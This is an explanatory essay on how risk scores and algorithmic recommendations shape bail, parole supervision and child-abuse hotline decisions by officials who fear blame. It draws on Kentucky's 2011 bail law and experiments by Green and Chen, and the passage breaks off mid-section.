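# How risk scores and AI recommendations change the decisions of officials who can be blamed for mistakes

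## Who uses risk scores, and which of their mistakes attract blame?

A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded facts, that ranks people or cases by the chance of a bad outcome, such as a missed court date, a new arrest or a child's removal to foster care. In the United States, judges consult risk scores when they set bail. Parole and probation officers use them to decide how closely to watch someone, and child-protection staff use them to choose which reports of abuse to investigate. According to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer on the criminal courts, officials have assessed risk since at least the 1930s, at first by expert judgement and later with statistical formulas, and nearly every state now does so in some form.

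An official who is given a risk score usually still makes the decision and can be blamed for it. Besides informing the official, the score may make them pay more attention to a danger, and it may change who takes the blame if the decision turns out badly. For example, a parole officer who reads "high risk" learns something about the person on parole, and also learns that those words will be in the file if that person hurts someone.

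### Three cases

When a teacher phones a county's child-abuse hotline about a pupil, a call screener records the allegation, looks up the family's history and decides whether to send an investigator or close the call. Many agencies give their staff a fixed list of weighted questions for judging risk, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026), so the people who make the decision may also supply the answers behind the score. A few agencies instead run a statistical model over government records. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has done this since August 2016, the screener sees a score from 1 to 20 as the call comes in, and a supervisor who reviews intake decisions can overrule the screener. *The Number That Knocks* (2026), written by PMC Intelligence Desk for a campaigning group critical of such tools, reports that the score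 is not shown to the family, the family's lawyer or the judge who may later rule on custody.

When a man leaves prison on parole, a parole officer typically interviews him soon after release and enters his answers and criminal record into a scoring form. Agency policy ties each band of scores to a level of supervision, which sets how often he reports, receives home visits from the officer and takes drug tests. The officer sees the score and can propose a different level, but the senior officer in charge of the unit usually has to approve the change.

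In Louisiana, a risk score called TIGER can prevent a prisoner from seeking parole before a parole board considers the case. *У в'язницях США штучний інтелект прогнозуватиме, наскільки небезпечними можуть бути ув'язнені*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life that draws on an investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica, describes a nearly blind 70-year-old in a wheelchair who had no disciplinary violations but lost the chance to seek parole because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. The score was applied as a rule, and no official had to make the decision in their own name.

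An arrested person awaiting bail often sees a judge within a day or two. Before the hearing, a pretrial services officer collects the court records and, for many risk assessment tools, asks the defendant a set of questions. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976 (McKay, *Who decides?*, Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2025). The judge there receives an assessment and either releases the person without money bail or sets an amount, which a defence lawyer can ask to have lowered. Kentucky elects its district judges, so voters review their records, if not individual cases.

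### From points to a decision

People often use the word "algorithm" for several things that are easy to tell apart in the form Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013. The form had twelve questions, each worth a number of points. A woman would score 13 out of a possible 24 if she had no verified local address going back at least a year (2 points) and no verified means of support (1), faced a serious felony charge (1) for an offence committed while another case was pending (7), and had earlier misdemeanour convictions (2).

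Kentucky then grouped the scores into categories, calling 0 to 5 points low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Judges saw only the category, which was the same for this woman, with 13 points, as for someone with 6. One earlier felony conviction would have added a single point and made her high risk.

A recommendation is the action that a tool or policy attaches to a score. In June 2011 the Kentucky legislature, which wanted to spend less on jails, recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The woman's 13 points implied the same chance of trouble in July as they had in May, but the state now recommended that the judge set no money bail for her.

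An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. It is upward if the decision is stricter than recommended and downward if it is more lenient. A judge who set money bail for the woman after June 2011 would have made an upward override. A screener who closes a call that agency policy says to investigate makes a downward override. A Kentucky judge who released someone with 14 points did not make an override, because the law provided no recommendation in that case. An override rate is therefore meaningful only where a recommendation exists.

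Risk categories can mislead even when the underlying scores are sound. The federal courts use a pretrial tool that sorts defendants into levels 1 to 5. Fewer than 20 per cent of defendants at level 5 face a new charge while on release, according to research by Laurel Eckhouse and colleagues cited in The Appeal, but a judge might reasonably assume that almost all of them would cause trouble. A judge who detains most people at level 5 may therefore be misreading the scale rather than trying to avoid blame.

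Alex Albright, the economist whose Kentucky study McKay describes, places decisions on a spectrum. At one end, the official gets no computed information. At the next level the official gets a prediction alone, and then a prediction with a recommendation. At the other end, a rule dictates the outcome, as in the Louisiana case. Public debate is mostly about the two ends, but bail hearings, parole supervision and hotline calls mostly fall in between, where a person makes the final decision.

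### Which mistakes come to light

In August 2018 a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, gun and traffic charges. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial. Nobody can find out whether he would have come to court if the judge had released him. But when a judge releases a defendant who then robs someone, there is a victim, a date and a release order with the judge's name on it.

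McKay points out that the same imbalance affects lenders, who see which borrowers default but never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid. This general problem is called selective outcomes. When an official acts strictly, no one sees what the person would have done if released or left alone. This protects strict officials from criticism, because no one can show that a detained person would have been harmless. It also makes research harder. If nearly all the defendants a judge releases return to court, the judge may be excellent at assessing people or may be jailing everyone about whom there is the slightest doubt, and researchers can't tell which from the return rate alone.

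Child protection has a further difficulty, because harm inside a home can stay hidden for years. A screener who wrongly closes a call may never learn of the mistake unless the child reaches a hospital or dies. Lenient mistakes are therefore partly hidden too, but the ones that surface are the most serious, and they can be traced to the person who closed the call. When an agency removes a child who would have been safe at home, the family may protest and a court may return the child. But a year at home without incident is weak evidence that the removal was wrong, because the parents might have changed in response to it.

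The tools have the same gap, because no database records what happens in every home. Allegheny's model instead estimates the chance that the county will place a child in foster care within two years, which the county itself decides. PMC Intelligence Desk concludes that such a model mainly learns which families the agency used to pursue. That reading is partisan, and many placements do follow real danger, but the concern about the data is sound. Criminal-justice tools have a milder form of this problem, because many count a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The Appeal notes that arrests reflect where police patrol as well as what people do.

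Detaining more people fills jails and costs money, which is why Kentucky's legislature acted. But the state as a whole pays for needless detentions, years later, and no single judge is blamed for the expense.

### What blame can do to a decision

Blame pressure is the personal harm an official expects if a decision turns out badly, such as criticism, discipline, a lawsuit or a lost election. An elected judge is under blame pressure if she fears that an opponent will run an advertisement about a defendant she released, even if no one ever does.

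The likely result is over-caution, which means that an official chooses a stricter action than he would if he weighed both kinds of mistake by the harm they really do. Suppose everyone agreed that one needless detention does a quarter as much harm as one crime by a released defendant. A judge who weighed the two mistakes that way would detain people with more than a 20 per cent chance of offending. If he gave needless detentions only a quarter of their proper weight, he would detain people with more than about a 6 per cent chance. He would then be jailing everyone between those two thresholds because of over-caution. This definition depends on how much harm each mistake does, and people disagree about that, so a high detention rate alone does not prove over-caution.

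Human Rights Watch found that judges in Santa Cruz County, California, followed 84 per cent of recommendations to detain but 47 per cent of those to release, The Appeal reports. In Alameda County, judges set bail for three-quarters of the defendants whom the tool labelled low-risk. Pressure to avoid blame could explain this pattern, but so could judges knowing things about the defendants that the tool left out. Here too, the percentages alone cannot separate the two explanations.

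Cover is the reduction in blame that an official expects for a mistake made by following a recommendation. Albright argues that the Kentucky law gave judges cover because some of the blame for a bad release could go to the legislature, which had recommended release. Cover can equally favour strictness. A screener who follows policy in sending an investigator has little to explain if the investigator finds nothing.

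Automation bias means following a tool's output, or its failure to raise an alert, when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, government records contain little about families who pay for their own doctors and have never claimed a benefit, so models that run on those records have little data on them. A screener shows automation bias if a paediatrician phones about a suspicious fracture in such a family and she closes the call because the score is low. An officer who signs an AI-drafted case note without noticing that it contradicts her own visit makes the same kind of error. Automation bias is easy to confuse with a wish to avoid blame, since both lead officials to follow the tool. But an official with automation bias trusts the score, whereas one who wants to avoid blame may privately think it wrong and follow it anyway.

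A ratchet is a change towards strictness that is easier to make than to reverse, so strictness builds up over time. After a child's death, an agency might lower the score at which staff must investigate. Raising it again would take a director willing to answer for the next death, so the lower threshold stays. If the agency lowers it further after two more deaths in the next ten years, it will end up investigating far more families than anyone decided it should.

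### How researchers get round the missing outcomes

The cleanest way to measure a score's effect is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which cases or officials get the score. With enough cases, the two groups are alike in everything else, so any difference in decisions, or in the harm that follows across each whole group, comes from the score. Some trials use invented cases. In a controlled experiment by Jennifer Skeem and colleagues, which The Appeal summarises, more than 300 judges read about a defendant who was either poor or well off, with or without risk information. Seeing the risk information made them 15 percentage points less likely to jail the well-off defendant and 15 points more likely to jail the poor one. Experiments like this are good at showing how people read a score but poor at showing the effect of blame, because judges risk no embarrassment over an invented defendant.

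Where nobody has run a trial, researchers can use a score cut-off instead. They compare cases just above and below it and attribute a sudden jump in decisions to whatever changes at that point. In Kentucky, a defendant with 13 points differed very little from one with 14, but after June 2011 only the one with 13 came with a recommendation of release. The comparison fails if staff slightly alter their answers to move people across the cut-off. It also applies only to cases near the cut-off, so it doesn't show how judges would treat someone with 3 points.

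In Kentucky, the label changed from moderate to high at the same score as the recommendation did, so comparing defendants on either side of that line cannot separate the two effects. But the labels were already in use before the law passed, which let Albright compare how decisions on each side changed once the recommendation took effect. The law gave no advice about high-risk defendants, so changes in how judges treated them indicate what would have happened to moderate-risk defendants without the recommendation. This assumes that decisions about both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The comparison would be misleading if judges who felt obliged to release more moderate-risk people became harsher with high-risk ones to compensate.

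### Where the tools stand in late 2026

The Department of Justice's public *AI Inventory* for 2025 lists 315 uses of AI, 188 of them active, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. Most are for other purposes, such as facial recognition and legal research, so the total doesn't show how widely the department uses risk scores. But FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* describes two risk scores. The federal prison service uses BRAVO to predict misconduct by new inmates and set their security level, and the department uses PATTERN to predict reoffending. The department rates 114 of the listed uses, including PATTERN, as "high-impact", meaning they can seriously affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must apply minimum risk controls to such uses and stop any whose risks they cannot properly reduce.

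Child welfare is at an earlier stage. On 28 May 2026 the federal government opened a $6 million competition for state, territorial and tribal agencies to pilot predictive analytics. In the Administration for Children and Families' *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), officials said models would identify low-risk families whom staff could safely leave alone and flag high-risk cases for immediate attention. The grant terms, in the agency's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), list hotline intake among the preferred uses. They also require applicants to plan how they will set and check their risk thresholds, with room for "clinical overrides".

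Texas, Ohio, New Jersey and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation are among ten jurisdictions that won federal grants to test predictive analytics in child welfare, according to OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026). Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026) says the state will build its models in-house and wants them to inform decisions on intervention, placement and family reunification. Only a handful of agencies had adopted such models before, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Alex Adams, the federal official in charge, told StateScoop that the projects offer "decision support, not decision making". Officials would still formally make the decisions, but how free a caseworker feels to disagree with a score depends a good deal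 on what happens to colleagues who disagreed and turned out to be wrong.

Michigan's prisons scheduled a pilot of a new classification tool for 1 December 2026, at selected men's facilities. The state holds about 32,000 people at four security levels, numbered I, II, IV and V. Prisoners at the lowest level move about most freely and prepare for release, while those at the highest are closely supervised and move about least, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan prisons using AI to determine inmate potential for violence*. The corrections department developed the tool with the nonprofit Recidiviz and expects it to predict violence about 30 per cent more accurately than the present system, according to Mathews (2026), in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*. The department has not explained how it arrived at that figure, or said whether the tool will set a prisoner's level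 or only recommend one to staff, as bzh.life notes. The tool will also use real-time data, whereas the present system waits for scheduled updates, so a fight could raise a prisoner's level within days. The department has not yet published the rules that will determine whether six months without incident would lower it as quickly.

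## How can a score change a decision without telling the official anything new?

When a new Kentucky law introduced recommendations for release without money bail in June 2011, judges who already used the risk categories learned nothing new about any defendant. If a score affects decisions only by informing the official, the law should not have changed what those judges did.

A risk score ordinarily changes a decision by changing the official's estimate of the risk, which is called the information channel. Two other channels can change the decision without changing that estimate. In the incentive channel, a recommendation changes how much the official expects to suffer for a mistake. In the attention channel, seeing a score leads the official to give more weight to risk and less to a defendant's liberty or a family's wish to stay together. Any of the three could lead a judge to set bail after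 seeing a high score, and the bail order would look the same.

### Changing the estimate

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 40 per cent chance of missing court or being arrested again, sees a score of 20 per cent and settles on 30. The judge's estimate has moved halfway to the score. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, measured this kind of influence on estimates about 500 real felony defendants. They recruited 554 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant estimated the risk for 25 defendants, and the researchers randomly chose which participants saw a score.

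Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, it raised those estimates 25.9 per cent more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4 per cent more likely to set their estimates above the score if the defendant was black. So two defendants with the same score may get different estimates, even though the tool did not use race.

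These participants never had to decide whether to jail anyone. How a person acts on an estimate of 30 per cent depends on how serious they think each mistake would be and who would bear the consequences.

### What a mistake costs the official

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, models the incentive channel with a judge who cares only about the blowback from each decision. If the judge releases a defendant without money bail, the defendant will miss court or be arrested again with probability p. The judge is then blamed for the misconduct, and Albright writes the size of that blame as c(m). The judge faces no blame if the defendant behaves, so the expected blame from leniency is p × c(m).

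If the judge sets money bail instead, there is a chance, q, that the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail. Detention has a cost to the judge, c(d), such as a complaint from the defence or pressure over a crowded jail. A defendant who pays goes free and may then commit a crime. Albright sets the judge's blame for that crime at zero, because a judge who demanded money from that defendant seems to have been right to worry. The expected cost to the judge of setting money bail is therefore q × c(d).

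The judge chooses the cheaper option, and so sets bail when

p × c(m) > q × c(d).

Dividing both sides by c(m) gives a cut-off for the risk, p. The judge is strict with anyone whose p is higher than q × c(d) / c(m).

As an invented example, suppose half of the defendants who get money bail cannot pay, so q is 0.5. If a detention brings the judge 1 unit of trouble and a bad release brings 10, the cut-off is 0.5 × 1 / 10, or 5 per cent. Now suppose the state recommends release, so the judge can point to that recommendation if the release goes badly. If this lowers the blame from 10 to 6, the cut-off rises to 8.3 per cent. A recommendation to detain has the opposite effect, because a judge who defies it and is wrong looks reckless. If that doubles the blame to 20, the cut-off falls to 2.5 per cent.

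These changes in the cut-off are small, but many defendants may fall between the old and new ones. Suppose there are 100 defendants, ten at each of these levels of risk: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 15 and 30 per cent. The table shows what happens to them if every case carries the same recommendation and paying bail doesn't change how people behave.

| Recommendation | Blame for a bad release | Cut-off | Given money bail | Jailed | Expected number who offend or miss court |
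|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5% | 60 | 30 | 4.80 |
| Release | 6 | 8.3% | 30 | 15 | 5.85 |
| Detain | 20 | 2.5% | 80 | 40 | 4.45 |

The recommendation to release keeps 15 people out of jail and leads to about one more offence or missed court date. The recommendation to detain puts ten more people in jail and prevents about a third of an offence or missed court date, because the people it affects have a risk of only 3 or 4 per cent. Defendants with a 30 per cent risk get money bail in every row. Because the judge would be strict with the riskiest defendants anyway, a recommendation to detain has an effect in this model only if the policy's threshold for detention is lower than the judge's.

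The model also suggests why money bail appeals to a cautious judge. If nine in ten defendants can pay, q is only 0.1 and the cut-off falls to 1 per cent. The judge would then set bail for nearly everyone, which jails few people and protects the judge from blame for all of them. If the judge suffered equally for every crime, whether or not the defendant had paid bail, then bail would be worth setting only for the crimes it prevented. In that case q would cancel out, and the cut-off would be c(d) / c(m), or 10 per cent.

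Whether the judge in this example is over-cautious depends on how much harm a crime by a released defendant does compared with a detention. If it does ten times as much harm, the right cut-off is 10 per cent and the judge's own is 5 per cent, so a recommendation to release moves the judge most of the way to the right cut-off. If it does 20 times as much harm, the judge's 5 per cent was already right, and the same recommendation makes the judge too lenient. So evidence that a recommendation changed decisions by changing blame does not show whether it improved them.

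Albright's evidence that blame shifts in this way is anecdotal. In New York City, after changes to the bail laws, judges often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a person released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the risk assessment. A school therapist, asked about a tool that flags patients at risk, described how hard it is to hear that someone is high risk when "you're just going to let them go". These examples show that people think about protection from blame and the danger of defying a tool, but not whether a recommendation cuts blame from 10 to 6 or only from 10 to 9.9.

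### When defying the advice costs extra

In Albright's account of Kentucky, a recommendation to release makes a bad release less damaging to the official. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) instead assumes that a mistake is more damaging than usual to an official who went against the tool's advice, and no less damaging than usual to one who followed it.

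Suppose needless strictness brings an official a loss of 1 and harm after leniency brings a loss of 10. Without advice, an official who minimises expected loss is strict when the risk is above 1 / (1 + 10), or 9.1 per cent. If the tool recommends strictness, and harm that follows from defying it adds a loss of 10, the cut-off falls to 1 / (1 + 20), or 4.8 per cent. If the tool instead recommends leniency, and needless strictness against that advice adds a loss of 1, the cut-off rises to 2 / (2 + 10), or 16.7 per cent. The official follows the advice more often in both cases.

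Following good advice is usually sensible because it carries information, but the model predicts that the official will over-respond, moving further than the information justifies. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with an official and a tool that each have one clue. Each clue is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and leniency leads to harm whenever the two add up to 1 or more. The tool recommends strictness if its clue is above a half. The official sees only that recommendation and their own clue.

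Suppose needless strictness counts as a loss of 1 and harm as a loss of 3. An official working alone should be strict when their own clue is above 0.25. If the tool recommends strictness, its clue is above 0.5, which makes harm more likely, so the official should be strict above 0.125. But if defying the tool and being wrong brings an extra penalty of 4, the official is strict above 0.0625. The drop from 0.25 to 0.125 is a sensible use of information, while the further drop to 0.0625 comes from fear of the penalty. An official whose clue is 0.1 has good reason to be lenient even after hearing the recommendation, but the penalty leads them to be strict.

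In this example, the fear of defying the tool only slightly reduces the benefit of its advice. The average loss from mistakes is 0.375 per case if the official works alone, 0.188 with the advice, and 0.195 with the advice and the fear. But McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some other settings, any recommendation makes decisions worse than giving none. An official who is certain of the outcome can defy the tool without risking a mistake. The danger is therefore greatest when outcomes are hard to predict, and officials who decide on bail or screen hotline calls are rarely certain of them.

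This can happen even when a tool makes no recommendation. A screener in Allegheny County may well read a score of 19 out of 20 as advice to investigate. McLaughlin and Spiess extend the model to such implicit recommendations by letting the extra penalty for a bad outcome grow with the score. An official who closes a case with a high score then risks more than one who closes a similar case with a middling score, even if both have good reasons to think the family is safe. A score alone can therefore supply information and change incentives at the same time, which makes the channels harder to separate.

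A mistake may be worse for an official who defied a tool, for both institutional and psychological reasons. After a bad outcome, an auditor or lawyer will look for departures from accepted practice, and a decision that went against a recommendation is an obvious one. The psychological explanation draws on prospect theory, a model of choice by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. If officials treat the recommendation as their reference point, a mistake they could have avoided by following it feels like a loss. The model gives the cut-offs of 4.8 and 16.7 per cent above if losses weigh twice as much as gains.

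The two answers lead to different predictions. Institutions mostly punish mistakes they can see, and nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done outside. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that the penalties are therefore likely to be lopsided, since a judge who defies advice to detain may be punished, while one who defies advice to release probably won't be. If these penalties are the only reason judges avoid defying advice, advice to detain makes them stricter but advice to release has little effect beyond the information it provides, so a tool that gave both kinds of advice would make judges stricter overall. If the reason is psychological, officials can feel discomfort even when nobody else would discover the mistake, so advice to release should also affect their decisions.

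Albright's model gives a different reason why advice to release should work: officials who follow it are blamed less if the release proves to be a visible mistake. Albright estimates that the recommendations in Kentucky increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. This result counts against a purely institutional version of McLaughlin and Spiess's model with no penalty for needless strictness, but it fits Albright's account and the psychological one equally well.

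The models also differ on whether following the advice more closely is bad. McLaughlin and Spiess mostly assume that the official and the tool's designer agree about how much each mistake matters, so responding to the advice more than its information justifies makes decisions worse. Albright's judge weighs the two mistakes by blame, and may start out much too strict. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if the official weighs the mistakes wrongly, a reluctance to defy the tool can improve decisions by bringing them closer to what the designer wants. In bail and child protection, where officials are blamed much more for one mistake than the other, this case may matter more than the one where official and designer agree. Even there, the reluctance helps only if the designer has weighed the mistakes better than the official has.

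In the last variant, overriding the recommendation takes extra work. Some agencies require a form or a supervisor's approval for any departure, whether or not it turns out well. Kentucky's rule took little effort to satisfy, since a judge only had to say a few words such as "flight risk" to the pretrial officer over the phone. But if overriding a recommendation to detain were more trouble to a judge than a needless detention, the judge would jail even a defendant known to be harmless. Fear of blame for mistakes would never produce that result, because releasing a harmless person is not a mistake.

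### Giving risk more weight

Both models explain how a recommendation could change decisions by changing the downsides of an official's options. A score could also change decisions by drawing attention to the risk it measures, even without a recommendation or the threat of blame. A judge deciding on bail is supposed to weigh the risk of a crime against the defendant's liberty, job and family, but the score measures only the risk. Critics of pretrial tools, including more than 100 civil rights and social justice organisations, have warned that the score will make judges treat defendants more harshly.

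The claim is hard to test because a score that changes how much weight an official gives to risk usually also changes the official's estimate of that risk. In the experiment by Jennifer Skeem and colleagues, judges read about a poor or a well-off defendant. The experiment recorded only the judges' decisions, so it could not show whether they had come to care more about risk or had changed their minds about how risky each defendant was.

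Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to get round this problem. They recruited 2,140 people through Mechanical Turk and assigned about half to pretrial cases and half to applications for government home-improvement loans. Half of each group saw a risk score, given as a percentage in steps of ten, with no advice on what to do. Three-quarters of the participants decided whether to release or detain a defendant, or whether to approve or reject a loan. The rest only estimated the risk.

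Green and Chen used the average risk estimate from one group as a stand-in for what the other group believed. They didn't ask the same people for both an estimate and a decision because estimating risk draws attention to it, which would have hidden the effect they were looking for. For each of the 300 defendants and 300 loan applicants, they had about 18 estimates from people who saw the score and about 18 from people who did not. They could then compare decisions made with and without the score at the same level of perceived risk. If the score only informed people, those decisions should have matched.

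They didn't match, as these modelled rates of detention and rejection show.

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

In the pretrial cases, the score made participants' decisions depend more on perceived risk. Each extra 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Participants became more lenient with people they saw as safe and harsher with people they saw as dangerous. Overall they detained slightly fewer defendants, 42.1 per cent instead of 44.5, so the score did not simply make them more cautious. But they saw black defendants as riskier on average, so black defendants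 benefited less from the change. Green and Chen used a simulation to isolate the effect of giving risk more weight, and found that it widened the gap between black and white detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, although both rates fell.

The loan results look more like over-caution. The score lowered participants' average estimate of the chance of default from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, so they should have approved many more loans. Yet they rejected 23.1 per cent of applications with the score and 22.1 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. At the same perceived risk, seeing the score roughly doubled the odds of rejection. In Green and Chen's simulation, better estimates alone would have cut rejections from 22.2 to 14.9 per cent, but participants' greater aversion to risk raised them to 23.2 per cent.

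Green and Chen considered whether the score had made people more confident in their estimates. That might explain the pretrial pattern, since people who trust their estimates should act on them more decisively in both directions. It does not explain why participants who saw the score rejected more loans even when they perceived the risk as close to zero. These participants also reported no more confidence than the others.

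A harder objection is that the people who made decisions may not have shared the beliefs of those who made estimates. The estimators could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for accuracy, so they had a reason to copy the score's numbers. The deciders had no such bonus and did not have to estimate the risk. Without the score, the estimators put the risk of default at 38.5 per cent, although only about 15 per cent of these borrowers had defaulted. The score may have corrected the estimators' figure without changing the deciders' general sense of how risky the loans were. Rejections would then have stayed about the same, as they did, even if the score did not change how much weight the deciders gave to risk.

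Green and Chen reply that the score lowered the estimated risk for 92 per cent of applicants, yet made rejection more likely for almost half of that group. They find it implausible that the same score lowered estimates in one group of participants and raised them in another. But each applicant's rejection rate was based on only about 40 decisions with the score and 40 without, so chance alone would raise many rates and lower many others. Their reply would be stronger if the deciders had ignored the score completely, but they clearly did not, since applicants whose estimated risk fell furthest also tended to do better in the decisions. The deciders may have used the score to tell applicants apart without becoming more willing to lend in general.

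The pretrial result is open to a similar doubt. A record of missed court dates raised a defendant's perceived risk by about 28 points without the score, but only about 20 with it. If people took missed court dates as seriously as before when deciding whom to detain, the same difference in detention would accompany a smaller difference in perceived risk, and their decisions would seem more sensitive to risk. The pretrial pattern is also roughly what McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts if people read a low score as advice to release and a high one as advice to detain. Green and Chen's experiment is good evidence that better risk estimates need not lead to correspondingly better decisions, but weaker evidence that greater attention to risk is the reason.

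### What lay participants can show about officials

The deciders in Green and Chen's experiment were Mechanical Turk workers, who received $3 whatever they chose and faced no public blame for mistakes. This gives them an advantage over judges in a study of attention, because if the score changed how they weighed risk, fear for their careers can't have been the cause. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how strong the incentive channel is. A high score may affect a real judge's attention and incentives at once.

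Lay participants are also new to the task. A bail judge may have weighed risk against liberty thousands of times and formed habits that a score doesn't change. Or the judge may already think about little except risk, so a score can't increase their attention to it much. Green and Chen cite earlier research in which judges showed many of the same biases as other people, and financial professionals were more prone to some of them. They also note that racial patterns in their previous experiments resembled those among judges who use risk scores. It is therefore reasonable to expect the same general kind of effect in officials, but not to assume it will be the same size. The effect took different forms even between Green and Chen's own two settings, and they do not know why.

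*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where child-protection teams discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect, some with a risk score and some without. The staff paid attention to very high and very low scores but tended to dismiss those in the middle, and the study found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. Trained staff who discuss a case as a team may therefore respond to a score much less than a person clicking through 30 profiles alone. But a transcript records only what people say, so it may not show a shift in their attention. Green and Chen's participants did not seem to notice any change in themselves, and those who had seen the score even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

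### Observations that would separate the channels

Asking officials to explain their decisions is therefore unlikely to show which channel the score worked through. They may not notice a change in how they weigh risk, and they have good reason not to mention blame. Researchers instead need to study situations in which the channels would lead to different decisions.

In Kentucky, many judges already knew the risk category when the recommendation arrived, so it should not have changed their decisions by informing them. We also have no reason to expect more leniency from drawing their attention to a category they could already see. A rise in releases therefore suggests that the recommendation changed their incentives by protecting them from blame, but judges may also have followed it because they thought the legislature was entitled to set policy. Researchers could separate these explanations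 by comparing judges who are about to face the voters with judges who are about to retire, because protection from blame matters more before an election and a sense of duty should not vary with the election date.

Researchers could isolate the effect of attention by using scores that tell officials nothing new. If a group of officials already puts a defendant's risk at 30 per cent, a score of 30 per cent should not change their estimate. If they still detain that defendant more often after seeing the score, and the case is invented so nobody will blame them, a likely explanation is that they are paying more attention to risk. The researchers could ask the same officials for their own estimates after the last decision, so that the question doesn't prompt them to think about risk before they decide and the researchers don't have to rely on other people's estimates.

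To test the effect of incentives, an agency could show screeners the score for every call but keep it in the case file for only a random half of calls, and tell the screeners which calls those are. They would have the same information about families either way. If they sent investigators to more high-scoring families when the score was going into the file, the extra visits would be due to fear of what someone might later read there.

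## What happens when a tool starts or stops recommending leniency?

When governments change what a tool recommends, researchers can compare officials' decisions before and after. Kentucky's judges became more lenient after a law recommended release without money bail, and US immigration officers released people about half as often after their tool stopped recommending release. But a Virginia tool that recommended keeping low-risk offenders out of prison did not reduce the share who were locked up. In a randomised trial in Wisconsin, showing a judge a risk assessment made little difference to bail decisions.

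### Kentucky adds a recommendation

Kentucky's law, House Bill 463, took effect on 8 June 2011. Judges made bail decisions over the phone, usually in a few minutes, and could already ask the pretrial officer for the defendant's risk category. The law recommended no money bail for defendants in the low or moderate category (fewer than 14 points) but did not change how defendants were scored.

About 90 per cent of cases fell into those two categories, but judges had been setting no money bail in only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching what judges already did would have covered scores below 4 rather than scores below 14. The legislature was therefore asking judges to be much more lenient. With the same scores, it could have asked them to be less lenient by drawing the line at 2.

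Albright studied first bail decisions by district judges between 18 March 2011, when the state last adjusted the scoring, and 30 June 2013, just before it replaced the form. Under the same law, police had to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright left those offences out because otherwise the mix of defendants would have changed at the same time as the recommendation. That left about 131,000 cases.

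The broader of Albright's two comparisons sets low-risk and moderate-risk defendants against high-risk ones. Before the law, 31 per cent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants got no money bail. After it, that share rose by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half, relative to the high-risk group. (These figures are from the text of the study's April 2025 version. Its regression table lists 142,466 cases and a rise of 16 points.) Judges still set money bail for about half of the people for whom the law recommended none.

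High-risk defendants got no money bail about as often after the law as before it, so judges apparently did not offset the extra leniency by getting tougher on them. Decisions changed at every score that came with the recommendation. The share of defendants with no money bail rose 14.8 percentage points from 60 per cent among those with 0 points, and 10.1 percentage points from 18 per cent among those with 13 points.

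Albright's narrower comparison uses only the line between 13 and 14 points, where both the label and the recommendation change. The share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction also rises there, from about 40 to about 60 per cent. The differences in label and convictions existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the gap in judges' decisions before the law from the gap after it. The table shows how much more often judges set no money bail for defendants just below each line than for those just above it.

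| Line between categories | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Only 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points got no money bail, so an increase of 6.2 percentage points for defendants who scored just below 14 is a rise of about 40 per cent.

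### Were judges hearing the category for the first time?

Before the law, a judge and a pretrial officer could finish the call without mentioning the risk category. The law required them to discuss it. Some judges may therefore have changed their decisions because they now heard that a defendant was "moderate" risk, rather than because of the recommendation.

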